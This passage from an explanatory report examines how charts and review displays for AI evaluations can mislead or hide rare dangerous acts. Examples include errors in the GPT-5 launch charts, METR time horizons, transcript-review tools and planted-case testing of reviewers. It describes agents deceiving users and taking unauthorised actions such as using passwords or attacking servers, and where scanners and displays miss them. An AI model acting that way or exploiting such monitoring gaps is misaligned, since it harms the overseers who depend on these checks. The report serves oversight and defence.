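| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

With one exception, the standard tests also found every fault the viewers found. Li and colleagues consider the viewers' lower sensitivity an advantage, because many of the faults the viewers missed were too small to matter for later analysis. That is reasonable for regression, but the missed faults were real, and a safety reviewer may care about small differences if the acts behind them are serious.

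People did have one clear advantage, since nobody had to tell them what kind of fault to look for. The standard test for curves, by contrast, lost much of its power on a curve with many bends unless the analyst changed a setting from its recommended value.

These results may not apply to spotting a rare dangerous act, because the plots had 50 to 300 points and the faults changed the shape of the whole cloud of points. A viewer looking for one dark cell in each of 20 grids would have to check 2,000 cells. Li and colleagues also expect complex charts and weak patterns to require more viewers.

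### Lineups as signal detection

A standard lineup always contains a chart of the real data, and the viewer has to pick one of the charts. *Old Wine in a New Bottle?* (Long and Kay, 2024) argues that this makes the lineup an incomplete signal detection task. Researchers learn how often viewers pick the real chart when there is a pattern to find, but not how often viewers would report a pattern when there is none. Without both rates, researchers can't separate a viewer's sensitivity from their willingness to report a pattern.

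Long and Kay propose adding lineups in which all the charts come from the same source, and letting viewers answer that they see no significant difference. They also suggest rewarding good decisions and asking viewers how confident they are.

They demonstrated the analysis on an earlier experiment about colour scales, in which 59 people each judged 96 lineups of four charts. Only half of the lineups contained a chart from a different source. One participant reported a difference in 36 of the 48 lineups with such a chart (75%) and 15 of the 48 without one (31%), which gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.16. Two other participants had similar sensitivity with most of the colour scales, but one was much more willing to report a difference.

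That distinction would be useful for choosing reviewers. Someone who reports a difference in every lineup will never miss one, but their reports don't show which lineups contain one. Long and Kay's scoring counts any choice of a chart as a "yes", so a viewer who correctly senses that a lineup contains a difference but picks the wrong chart still gets a hit. This is a weakness because a reviewer deciding which cell to investigate also needs to pick the right chart.

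### Computer readers

Recruiting viewers for every suspicious chart would be slow, so researchers have tried to automate the job. Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained a neural network to estimate from a residual plot how far the residuals are from those of a sound regression. In simulations, the network was more sensitive than people but less sensitive than standard tests, and slightly less effective at detecting curved patterns.

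The network takes one plot at a time. In a pilot study, the researchers gave it a whole lineup of 20 plots, but the network performed poorly, partly because a lineup requires a much larger image. Every plot must also be in the same standard style, so a team that wanted to check heat maps of flags would have to train a new network.

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can try to read any chart. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests them with questions about scatter plots, but no study found so far has tested them on lineups. A team trying this should start with lineups that contain only null plots, to check whether the model picks some positions more often than others. Five answers from one model also shouldn't count as five viewers, because they would be far from independent.

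### The model behind a surprise

People compare charts with what they expect to see, even when they don't run a formal test. In *Interactive analysis needs theories of inference* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman introduces an article he wrote with Jessica Hullman about software for exploring data. In their account, an analyst who finds a chart surprising has some idea of what it should have looked like, and this idea is an implicit model of how the data arose. Looking at the chart is an informal check of that model. They therefore argue that exploring data and confirming a finding are more closely connected than people usually assume, and they reject the view that such software should only reveal what is in the data.

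For example, a reviewer who is surprised by one dark cell may be assuming that all models behave alike on the same task. If they already know that one model gets more flags than the others, and that hacking tasks get more flags than routine ones, a dark cell for that model on a hacking task may not be surprising at all. They could write this down as a formula:

expected flag rate = overall rate × model factor × task factor

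Null plots simulated from this formula would show what the grid should look like if those two facts explained everything. The real grid would stand out only if something else was happening, such as one model misbehaving on one task. Testing for this is often more useful than testing for any pattern at all, because few reviewers believe that every model and task has the same flag rate.

Software could let users state what they expect and then draw charts from it. But people often can't say exactly what they expected, and if they state it badly, the real chart will look strange even when nothing is wrong. Some discoveries also begin with a surprise that nobody could have described in advance. A reviewer could explore freely first and write down the expectation only when a pattern looks worth testing, but the lineup would then need viewers who haven't seen the real chart.

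A reviewer can also show the uncertainty on the original chart, for example with an interval around each rate. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes such displays as the visual counterpart of confidence intervals, and lineups as the counterpart of hypothesis tests. Intervals take less work than lineups and don't require new viewers. They are best for judging one rate at a time, while a lineup can test the shape of a whole chart.

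### When to open the transcripts

A lineup can show that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is dangerous. In an earlier example, a scanner wrongly flagged a wordy model more often than a terse one. Shuffling the model names would remove this difference from the null plots, so viewers might easily pick out the real chart. They would be right that the flag rates differ, even though neither model had misbehaved.

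A dangerous act can also look exactly like chance. If a scanner correctly flags one break-in among 20,000 runs and nothing else, each shuffled grid will also have one flagged run for the same task, so the real grid won't stand out. Two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 each occurred in a single run, so a lineup of flags by model could not have shown that either was serious.

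When there are only a few flags, reading the transcripts is usually a better test than a lineup. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each transcript could read all seven from the dark cell in 70 minutes, and would probably find about five unauthorised actions. A lineup with five colleagues might take less reading time, but the analyst would have to prepare the charts and find people who hadn't seen the dashboard. Even if all five picked the real grid, someone would still have to read the transcripts to find out what the model did.

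## Which published evaluation charts misled readers, and how?

Readers outside a company usually can't open the transcripts behind a published chart, so they depend on whoever drew it. In OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, two charts had bars that didn't match their labels. One showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that measures only capability, and the other showed a safety measure, how often models deceived users.

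### Wrong bars and a wrong number

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the coding chart showed scores of 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. This made GPT-5 seem far ahead of both, although it led o3 by less than six points. FlowingData, a website about charts, noticed that a bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%.

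The other chart in OpenAI's livestream labelled the "coding deception" rates as 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as high. The test gave agents coding tasks that they couldn't complete, for example because they had no network access, and measured the share of responses classified as deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published the same day, gives the rates as 0.17 and 0.47. PC Gamer reported that the chart OpenAI later put on its website gives a more precise 16.5% for GPT-5. A bar for 47.4% should be 2.9 times as high as one for 16.5%, so the livestream's bars were about right and the 50.0% label was wrong.

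The coding chart's numbers were correct, but its bars were drawn wrong. On the deception chart, the bars were right and one number was wrong. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, gave the same explanation in a Reddit comment that appears in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. VentureBeat reported that Altman blamed human error by tired staff working late and said the blog post and system card were accurate. There is no evidence of intent, and the wrong number on the deception chart made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

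Tech.co concluded the opposite, that the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. That would be true if the 50.0% label had been right. When a bar doesn't match its label, readers can't tell which is correct without the underlying data. OpenAI corrected both charts on its website, but PC Gamer noted that the original video was still on YouTube.

The system card's sycophancy results have a smaller problem of this kind. One column, marked "lower is better", lists scores such as 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, followed by −0.69 and −0.75. The negative numbers mean that sycophancy in real use fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users relative to GPT-4o, so they don't belong on the same scale as the scores. The accompanying text also swaps the first two scores, giving GPT-5 the worse one.

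### Scores from different tests

The corrected coding chart covered 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and some observers asked whether OpenAI had left out tasks that GPT-5 failed. They compared GPT-5's 74.9% with the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its launch post, all its runs used a fixed subset that it had validated on its own infrastructure. This explanation is plausible, and a fixed subset keeps comparisons between OpenAI's own models fair.

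The comparison with Claude is less certain. On all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. To match Claude's 74.5%, it would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23. It would probably have managed that if they were typical tasks, but not if they were unusually hard. A lead of 0.4 points is about two tasks, which is too few to show that one model is better at coding.

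Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI's system card. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists changes Apollo made after the card came out, including a stricter definition of deception in one test environment and a new prompt for the model that graded whether GPT-5 knew it was in a test. These changes may well be improvements, but they make the old and new safety scores hard to compare.

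### Shortened axes

A bar chart whose axis starts above zero exaggerates differences. A bar for 74.9% is 8% taller than one for 69.1% if the axis starts at zero, but 2.4 times as tall if the axis starts at 65%. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reproduces a Fox News chart in which the bar for one tax rate is six times as tall as the bar for a rate only 4.6 percentage points lower.

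They also ran three experiments to test whether a different design would prevent the exaggeration. In the first, 40 people saw bar and line charts with axes starting at 0%, 25% or 50%, and rated from 1 to 5 how different the values were or how fast they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36. The effect was about the same for bar charts as for line charts, which many guides exempt from the rule that an axis should start at zero.

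The second experiment, with 32 participants, tested two warnings built into the chart. Some bars had a visible break near the bottom, and others faded out to suggest that they continued below the axis. Neither design reliably reduced the exaggeration. In the third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the difference. Their estimates of the change were no less accurate when the axis was shortened, but they still rated the difference as larger. Overlooking the axis labels therefore does not fully explain the exaggeration.

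Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found the effect of shortened axes in 83.5% of participants across five studies, and teaching people how such charts mislead didn't remove it either. But the effect depends on the question people are asked. Long and Kay (2024) found that shortening the axis of grouped bar charts did not affect how well people compared or estimated the difference in length between two bars. This fits the third experiment, in which people read the change correctly but judged it to be more important.

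None of these experiments used AI evaluation charts, but the charts they used were simple, so the effect probably carries over. A dashboard that automatically fits the axis to the data could make a rise in the flag rate from 2.0% to 2.2% look alarming, and a small note about the axis probably wouldn't help much.

Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a National Review chart of temperatures that starts at 0°F, which makes a warming trend almost invisible. A zero-based axis can also hide differences between safety scores near 100%. In the system card's jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get a model to break its rules, GPT-5's thinking version gave acceptable answers to 99.9% of prompts about violence and o3 to 99.2%. On a chart 300 pixels high, those bars would differ by about two pixels, although o3's failure rate of 0.8% is eight times GPT-5's 0.1%.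 Charting the failure rates instead would make the difference visible with an axis that still starts at zero. It could also exaggerate a difference due to chance, since in a test of 1,000 prompts the bars would represent eight failures and one.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of language models stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose sharply. They called these "emergent abilities". Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

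Suppose that a question has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. For six models that improve in equal steps, the two measures look very different:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

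A chart of accuracy on whole answers is nearly flat for the first three models and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the weakest model has a 91% chance of scoring zero and the next weakest has a 55% chance, so the chart would often show no progress between them.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One was exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

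Wei replied that the exact answer is often what matters. An agent that needs ten correct steps to break into a server gets no access after nine, so a pass rate is the right measure of the danger. A chart of completed steps would give earlier warning, and an evaluator could publish both.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared with measures that give partial credit. The dispute is mainly about capability, but it matters for safety because developers have less time to prepare for a dangerous ability that appears without warning.

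### METR's time-horizon graph

A well-made chart can also mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. METR's time horizon graph plots the 50% time horizons of AI models against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures capability, mostly in software work, not safety.

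METR times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt it several times, and fits this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, so the 12-hour figure would badly mislead a company that needs reliable work.

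METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon are how long tasks take people, and that agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The name encourages people to think instead that the horizon is how long an AI can work alone. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

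Another common mistake is to treat a doubling of the horizon as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but it is the length of the tasks that doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph's logarithmic axis.

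People also read too much into individual points. A METR (2026) note on the limits of the method, written by one of the graph's main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author thinks it is pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A chart that ended at 20 hours would cut off most of that interval.

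The analysis also adds uncertainty. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%, according to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were better. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the same model's horizon by 40%.

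The overall trend is more reliable than any single point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all models about equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

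This doesn't answer the objection that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that estimated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against using METR's horizons to predict how much of a real research job a model can do, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the companies measured different work.

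By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It published a new version of its time horizon chart in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and readers who saw only the chart's rising line would miss the results. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

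### Missing and faulty error bars

Readers can at least see from METR's wide intervals that they shouldn't rank models by small differences. The GPT-5 system card gives its jailbreak and deception rates as single values. For some other safety tests, OpenAI explains in the text which changes are statistically significant and which are noise, but a reader who copies a number from a table loses that information.

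Missing error bars don't always matter. Even if each coding deception rate came from only 50 responses, the 30-point gap between GPT-5 (17%) and o3 (47%) would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so GPT-5 would still be clearly less deceptive on that test. The eightfold difference in failures on violence prompts is much less certain, because it may come from a handful of answers.

The standard formula for a 95% interval around a rate p from n runs is:

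p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

It works well for large samples and rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%. Elsewhere it can give impossible results. An alternative that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 includes every true rate that would be reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Standard formula | Wilson's formula |
|---|---|---|
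| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 of 200 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 6 of 200 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |

The first row is the most dangerous for a safety chart. After 200 clean runs, the standard formula gives no error bar, which implies certainty that the model never misbehaves. Under the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 1.5%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also gives no error bar, because every resample of 200 clean runs is clean.

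Both formulas also assume the runs are independent. Suppose a model attempts each of 25 tasks 200 times, always solving 15 and always failing the other ten. Its score is 60%, and the standard formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for 5,000 runs. But as an estimate of how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, the score is based on only 25 independent results, so the margin is about 19 points. METR deals with this by resampling families of similar tasks first, then tasks, then attempts, which is one reason its error bars are so wide.

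Overlapping error bars don't show that two models are equally good, either. Models that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard, so the difference between their scores is more certain than it looks from the separate bars. Suppose model A scores 74% on 500 tasks and model B scores 70%, with A solving 30 tasks that B fails and B solving 10 that A fails. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the bars overlap. But the margin on the four-point difference is only about 2.5 points, so A is probably better.

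## How should a review display be designed and tested?

Reviewers inside a company, unlike readers of a published chart, can open the transcripts behind the chart. A display for them should direct their attention to the transcripts worth reading and let them open those quickly. Several research groups have recently built displays for agent transcripts, but few have measured how much users miss.

### A timeline of one long run

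Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute described in October 2026, shows a run as coloured bands on a timeline. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on the research run of almost 13 million tokens. One band shows general research activities, such as debugging, and another shows task-specific steps, such as building a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context, and chose one label each time. The software keeps the most common of the five labels and merges neighbouring outputs that share it. In the task-specific band, this turns the 580 outputs into 129 phases, averaging 4.5 outputs each.

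The bands make the run much easier to follow. They show a long period of setup at the start and mostly drafting and self-review at the end. But they could easily hide a brief dangerous act, because neither set of labels has a category for unauthorised actions. If the agent copied a password while fixing a permissions problem, the judge would probably label that output as engineering, and the software would merge it with the ordinary engineering around it. Even if the judge had a suitable label and used it in two of its five readings, the band would show only the majority label.

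A grey strip under each band restores some of this information. Five readings make ten pairs, and the strip gets darker as more pairs differ. If four readings match and one differs, four pairs differ. If two readings are "dangerous" and three are "engineering", six pairs differ, so a dark mark would appear under what looks like a uniform phase. The reviewer would still have to pick that mark out from many others, because the readings differed on more than 100 outputs in each band.

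All five readings agreed on about 82% of the outputs, but that doesn't show they were accurate. The strip would be blank wherever all five made the same mistake. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, which might make shared blind spots more likely, although nobody tested this. To measure accuracy, Pilditch and colleagues would need labels that people had assigned independently.

The judge used the label "Hypothesising" only twice and never used "Analysis design", but Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. In another of their charts, only about 22,000 of 14.5 million tokens of new work are attributed to thinking up solutions. This fits the low count, but the two charts could share the same error because the software used the same judge's labels to divide up the tokens.

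Links are a better safeguard than the strip because they let a reviewer go from any label to the outputs behind it. The software also stores the judge's instructions, inputs and answers. The links and records help only if something prompts the reviewer to look, and an unbroken run of "engineering" labels gives them little reason to.

Some of Transect's default settings could also hide dangerous acts. The demonstration used custom scanners that read the agent's full text and tool-call details. The built-in phase scanner instead gives the judge shortened excerpts and tool names, so a command that deletes a folder might look the same as one that lists its contents. Some outputs get a label even though the judge never read them. If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose among them, Transect analyses the earliest successful one. For the affected task in the invented set, that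 would be one run out of 200, with about a 3% chance of containing an unauthorised action.

Users can change these settings, and Transect has some useful checks. Its report lists how many transcripts each scanner completed and any errors it recorded. It also warns when repeated readings agree suspiciously often (more than 95% of the time on average) or less than 80% of the time. By default, a second round of judging checks a random 5% of phases, with a minimum of three. In a run with 129 phases, it would check six. Even if that check were perfect and found no errors, up to 39% of the phases could still have the wrong label (at 95% confidence). The model doing the check also sees the original label, so it may agree too often.

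The demonstration had no comparison group. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much time reviewers save or what they miss.

### Comparing runs and searching collections

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for comparing repeated attempts at the same task. The software proposes milestones, such as finding a share price, and a developer edits the list. Lines connect the milestones in a flow diagram. A line's thickness shows how many attempts followed that path, and its colour shows whether they succeeded, failed or recovered after a failure.

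An earlier version had a small circular symbol for each run at each milestone. Each symbol showed whether the result was correct, the size of any error, the number of rounds, the order in which agents acted and how much each contributed. Experts found this overwhelming, so the designers replaced it with the flow diagram and moved the details to another screen. The experts' reaction is a good reason to show less at first, but it doesn't establish that people miss fewer problems with the simpler design.

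Simplifying also makes rare acts harder to see. InconLens's milestones recur across runs, so an act that occurs only once is unlikely to become one. The software looks for milestones only in the coordinating agent's messages, because the other agents' records contain so much low-level detail. In the run that Transect analysed, this restriction would leave out most of the text. Reviewers can still open the original logs in InconLens, but they would need some other reason to open the right one.

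An expert who had advised on the design of InconLens used it to review five failed attempts to rebalance an investment portfolio. She found that some attempts had stalled because a website required proof that the visitor was human. Five new experts then explored the same case in sessions of about 70 minutes. They liked the display and gave it average workload ratings of 2.2 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale. Yan and colleagues did not compare InconLens with ordinary logs or report how many problems the experts found and missed.

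*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models do more of the searching. Agents called scouts typically read 50 to 200 transcripts each and suggest patterns. Others, called investigators, test each suggestion on the whole collection or a large part of it. The final report includes only the patterns they confirm, with a count and a list of transcripts for each.

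This could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to write a scanner for, but only if a scout comes across it. The test collections had only 236 to 296 transcripts, so a single scout could read a large share of them. If eight scouts each read 200 random transcripts from the invented set of 20,000, they would have a 38% chance of seeing at least one of the six unauthorised actions. Scouts can also search by keyword or meaning, which would improve their chances if they searched for the right thing.

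Manglik and colleagues tested their Insights Generator reports by having twelve software engineers use either one of them or a rival system's report to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent's pass rate rose from 27.0% to an average of 57.4% with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the other. Sixteen engineers did a similar exercise with harder office tasks, where the averages were 20.5% and 18.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When twelve experts rated the individual findings in two of these reports, the systems scored almost the same, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

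These evaluations did not measure detection of rare dangerous acts either. An engineer can raise a pass rate by fixing common faults, and the rate would hardly change if the engineer missed a single break-in. The researchers also calculated what share of a list of known findings each report covered, but they compiled the list from the competing systems' own reports, so it would leave out any dangerous act that every system missed.

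Language models also judged the reports, but their preferences would be a poor guide for choosing a safety display. Manglik and colleagues removed findings that an automatic check had rated as unsupported by the transcripts, but in 13 of 16 direct comparisons the judges preferred the version that still contained them. A team that relied on such judges could choose a display that produces more false patterns.

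### Tests with something to find

Some studies have tested people on runs that contained known problems. In *DiLLS*, twelve people each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with layered summaries and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a plain log. They found an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 with the log. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a tool that lets developers step through an agent's run and see each change it made to the code. Six of ten participants found the bug in the agent's program with the tool, compared with two of twelve without it. With groups this small, a gap this large would arise about 7% of the time even if the tool made no difference. Participants in both studies knew that something had gone wrong, which reviewers usually don't.

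In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) generated a research paper about a run of their scientific agent, then inserted errors that contradicted the code or logs. Eight people had up to an hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the run's saved records and could question an AI assistant that searched them.

The people with the assistant found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the others found 0.25. Of the 33 problems the assisted group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the other group. The difference is large, but its size is very uncertain with only four people per group, and either the assistant or the extra records could have caused it. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that nobody planted. Participants had an hour to find several errors in the paper, so the experiment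 doesn't show how well people would find one dangerous act among thousands of runs.

A second experiment suggests why the organisation of the records matters. Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims in reports by three research agents, and had language models look for the false ones. In one report, they had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three automated checks missed the deletion. The evidence was in the logs, but it was spread over separate experiments, and no single record connected them.

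### Planting known cases

Airports already use planted cases in routine work. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's belongings. Screeners get feedback on whether they caught it, and the airport tracks their hit rates. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

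In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at a European airport caught an average of 88% of planted images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 planted images judged about a third of them (34%, after weighting) to be unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of the unrealistic images, the 88% average would mean they caught only 82% of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

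Fake transcripts could have similar flaws. If a tester inserts a command that deletes a folder, but the agent later reads a file from that folder, a careful reviewer will know the transcript is fake. It would be safer to adapt a real incident, or to have a model carry out the act in a sealed test environment and use that transcript.

A team could run the test like this:

1. Prepare cases at several levels of severity. For example, in ten the agent edits a file it was told to leave alone, in ten it uses a password it wasn't given, and in ten it attacks an outside server.
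2. Add them to the logs before any scanning or filtering, among ordinary runs of the same tasks.
3. Let reviewers work as usual. They can know that the team plants cases, but not when or how many.
4. For each case, record whether the scanner flagged it, whether a reviewer opened the transcript and whether they reported the act.
5. Record false alarms on ordinary runs and the time reviewers spend.
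6. Reveal the planted cases afterwards and remove them from all counts of real behaviour.

Recording each stage shows where cases are missed. Suppose the scanner flags 24 of the 30 cases, and reviewers open 20 of those and report 18. The overall hit rate is 60%, but a new chart could recover at most the four flagged cases that nobody opened. Catching the six unflagged cases would require a better scanner, and the last two were in transcripts that reviewers opened without recognising the act.

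People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planted cases should also be rare. A special session with 30 planted cases and 30 ordinary runs would probably overstate the hit rate in normal review. To make planted cases 1% of the total, the team would need 2,970 ordinary runs, which would take 495 hours to read at ten minutes each. Airports avoid this extra work by adding the test images to screeners' normal work. A team that spread its 30 cases over several months of normal review would add only about five hours of reading.

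### How much 30 cases can show

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted cases, the measured hit rate is 80%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 63% to 90%, so the reviewers may miss anywhere from a tenth to more than a third of such cases. The interval is much wider for a single level of severity:

| Planted cases caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
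| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Thirty cases are enough to reveal a display that hides most dangerous acts, but not to choose between two reasonable displays. If one group of reviewers catches 24 of 30 with a new display and another catches 18 of 30 with the old one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. The team would need about 80 cases for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates of 80% and 60%.

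These calculations treat the cases as independent. Ten versions of the same password theft provide much less information than ten different acts, because a reviewer who recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Thirty answers from one reviewer are also weak evidence of how their colleagues would do. A hit rate applies only to the kinds of acts the team thought to plant.

### Comparing charts with the same lineup

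Planted cases test every step from log to reviewer, but a lineup is a quicker way to choose between two designs, such as two colour scales. Researchers draw the same lineup in each design, show each version to a different group of people and compare how often each group picks the right chart.

*Variations of Q-Q Plots* (Loy, Follett and Hofmann, 2015) examines a chart that statisticians use to check whether data follows a bell curve. If it does, the points lie close to a sloping line. People tend to judge the shortest distance from a point to the line, when they should judge the vertical distance. There is good reason to expect a "de-trended" version, which makes the line horizontal, to work better, because the two distances are then the same and the chart uses the space better.

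The de-trended design, which made the line horizontal, worked worse than the original. The researchers drew 48 sets of data in three designs, making 144 lineups, and recruited 674 people online to judge ten lineups each. De-trending cut the odds of picking the right chart by about 40%. If half of the viewers solved a lineup in the original design, about 38% would be likely to solve it in the de-trended one. A third design, which added a grey band to show how much variation to expect, made no clear difference. Dashboard designers also rely on plausible rules about what people will notice, and these results are a good reason to test those rules.

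The choice of null plots also affects how hard a lineup is. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) recommends repeating each comparison with several sets of null plots, and used five. No viewer should see the same data twice, because they might remember the answer.

A team could use this method to choose a colour scale for the invented set. It would draw a grid with a known dark cell and 19 shuffled grids twice, once with a scale that ends at 100% and once with a scale that ends at 5%. If far more viewers solved the lineup with the 5% scale, the team should use it. Viewers would probably succeed more often than they would in normal work, though, because they know that one chart in the lineup is different.

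### Five design choices

The available evidence supports five choices, although no study has tested any of them on rare dangerous acts in AI logs:

| Design choice | Evidence | Type of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print counts with denominators, such as "7 of 200" | A percentage can hide a tiny sample or unfinished runs | Inference | More text in each cell |
| Show the highest scores as well as the average | In the sales-chart experiment by Albers and colleagues, adding monthly averages to a line chart helped people judge averages without hiding peaks | Direct test, but not on AI logs | One grading error can look like a dangerous act |
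| List every filter, exclusion and gap | Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts, and a count of zero could not have revealed it | Inference from an incident | Someone has to keep the list accurate |
| Read a random sample of unflagged runs | Manual checks by Dubois and colleagues found refusals that their keywords had missed | Inference from sampling theory and one case | Many hours of reading, with little chance of finding very rare acts |
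| Open the transcript at the relevant message in one step | Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw fuller records | Direct test of fuller records, but not of the link | Decisions take longer |

Denominators, lists of exclusions and links take little reviewer time, so most teams should probably start with those. Random checks take the most time, and a team looking for very rare acts would usually learn more by using those hours for planted cases.

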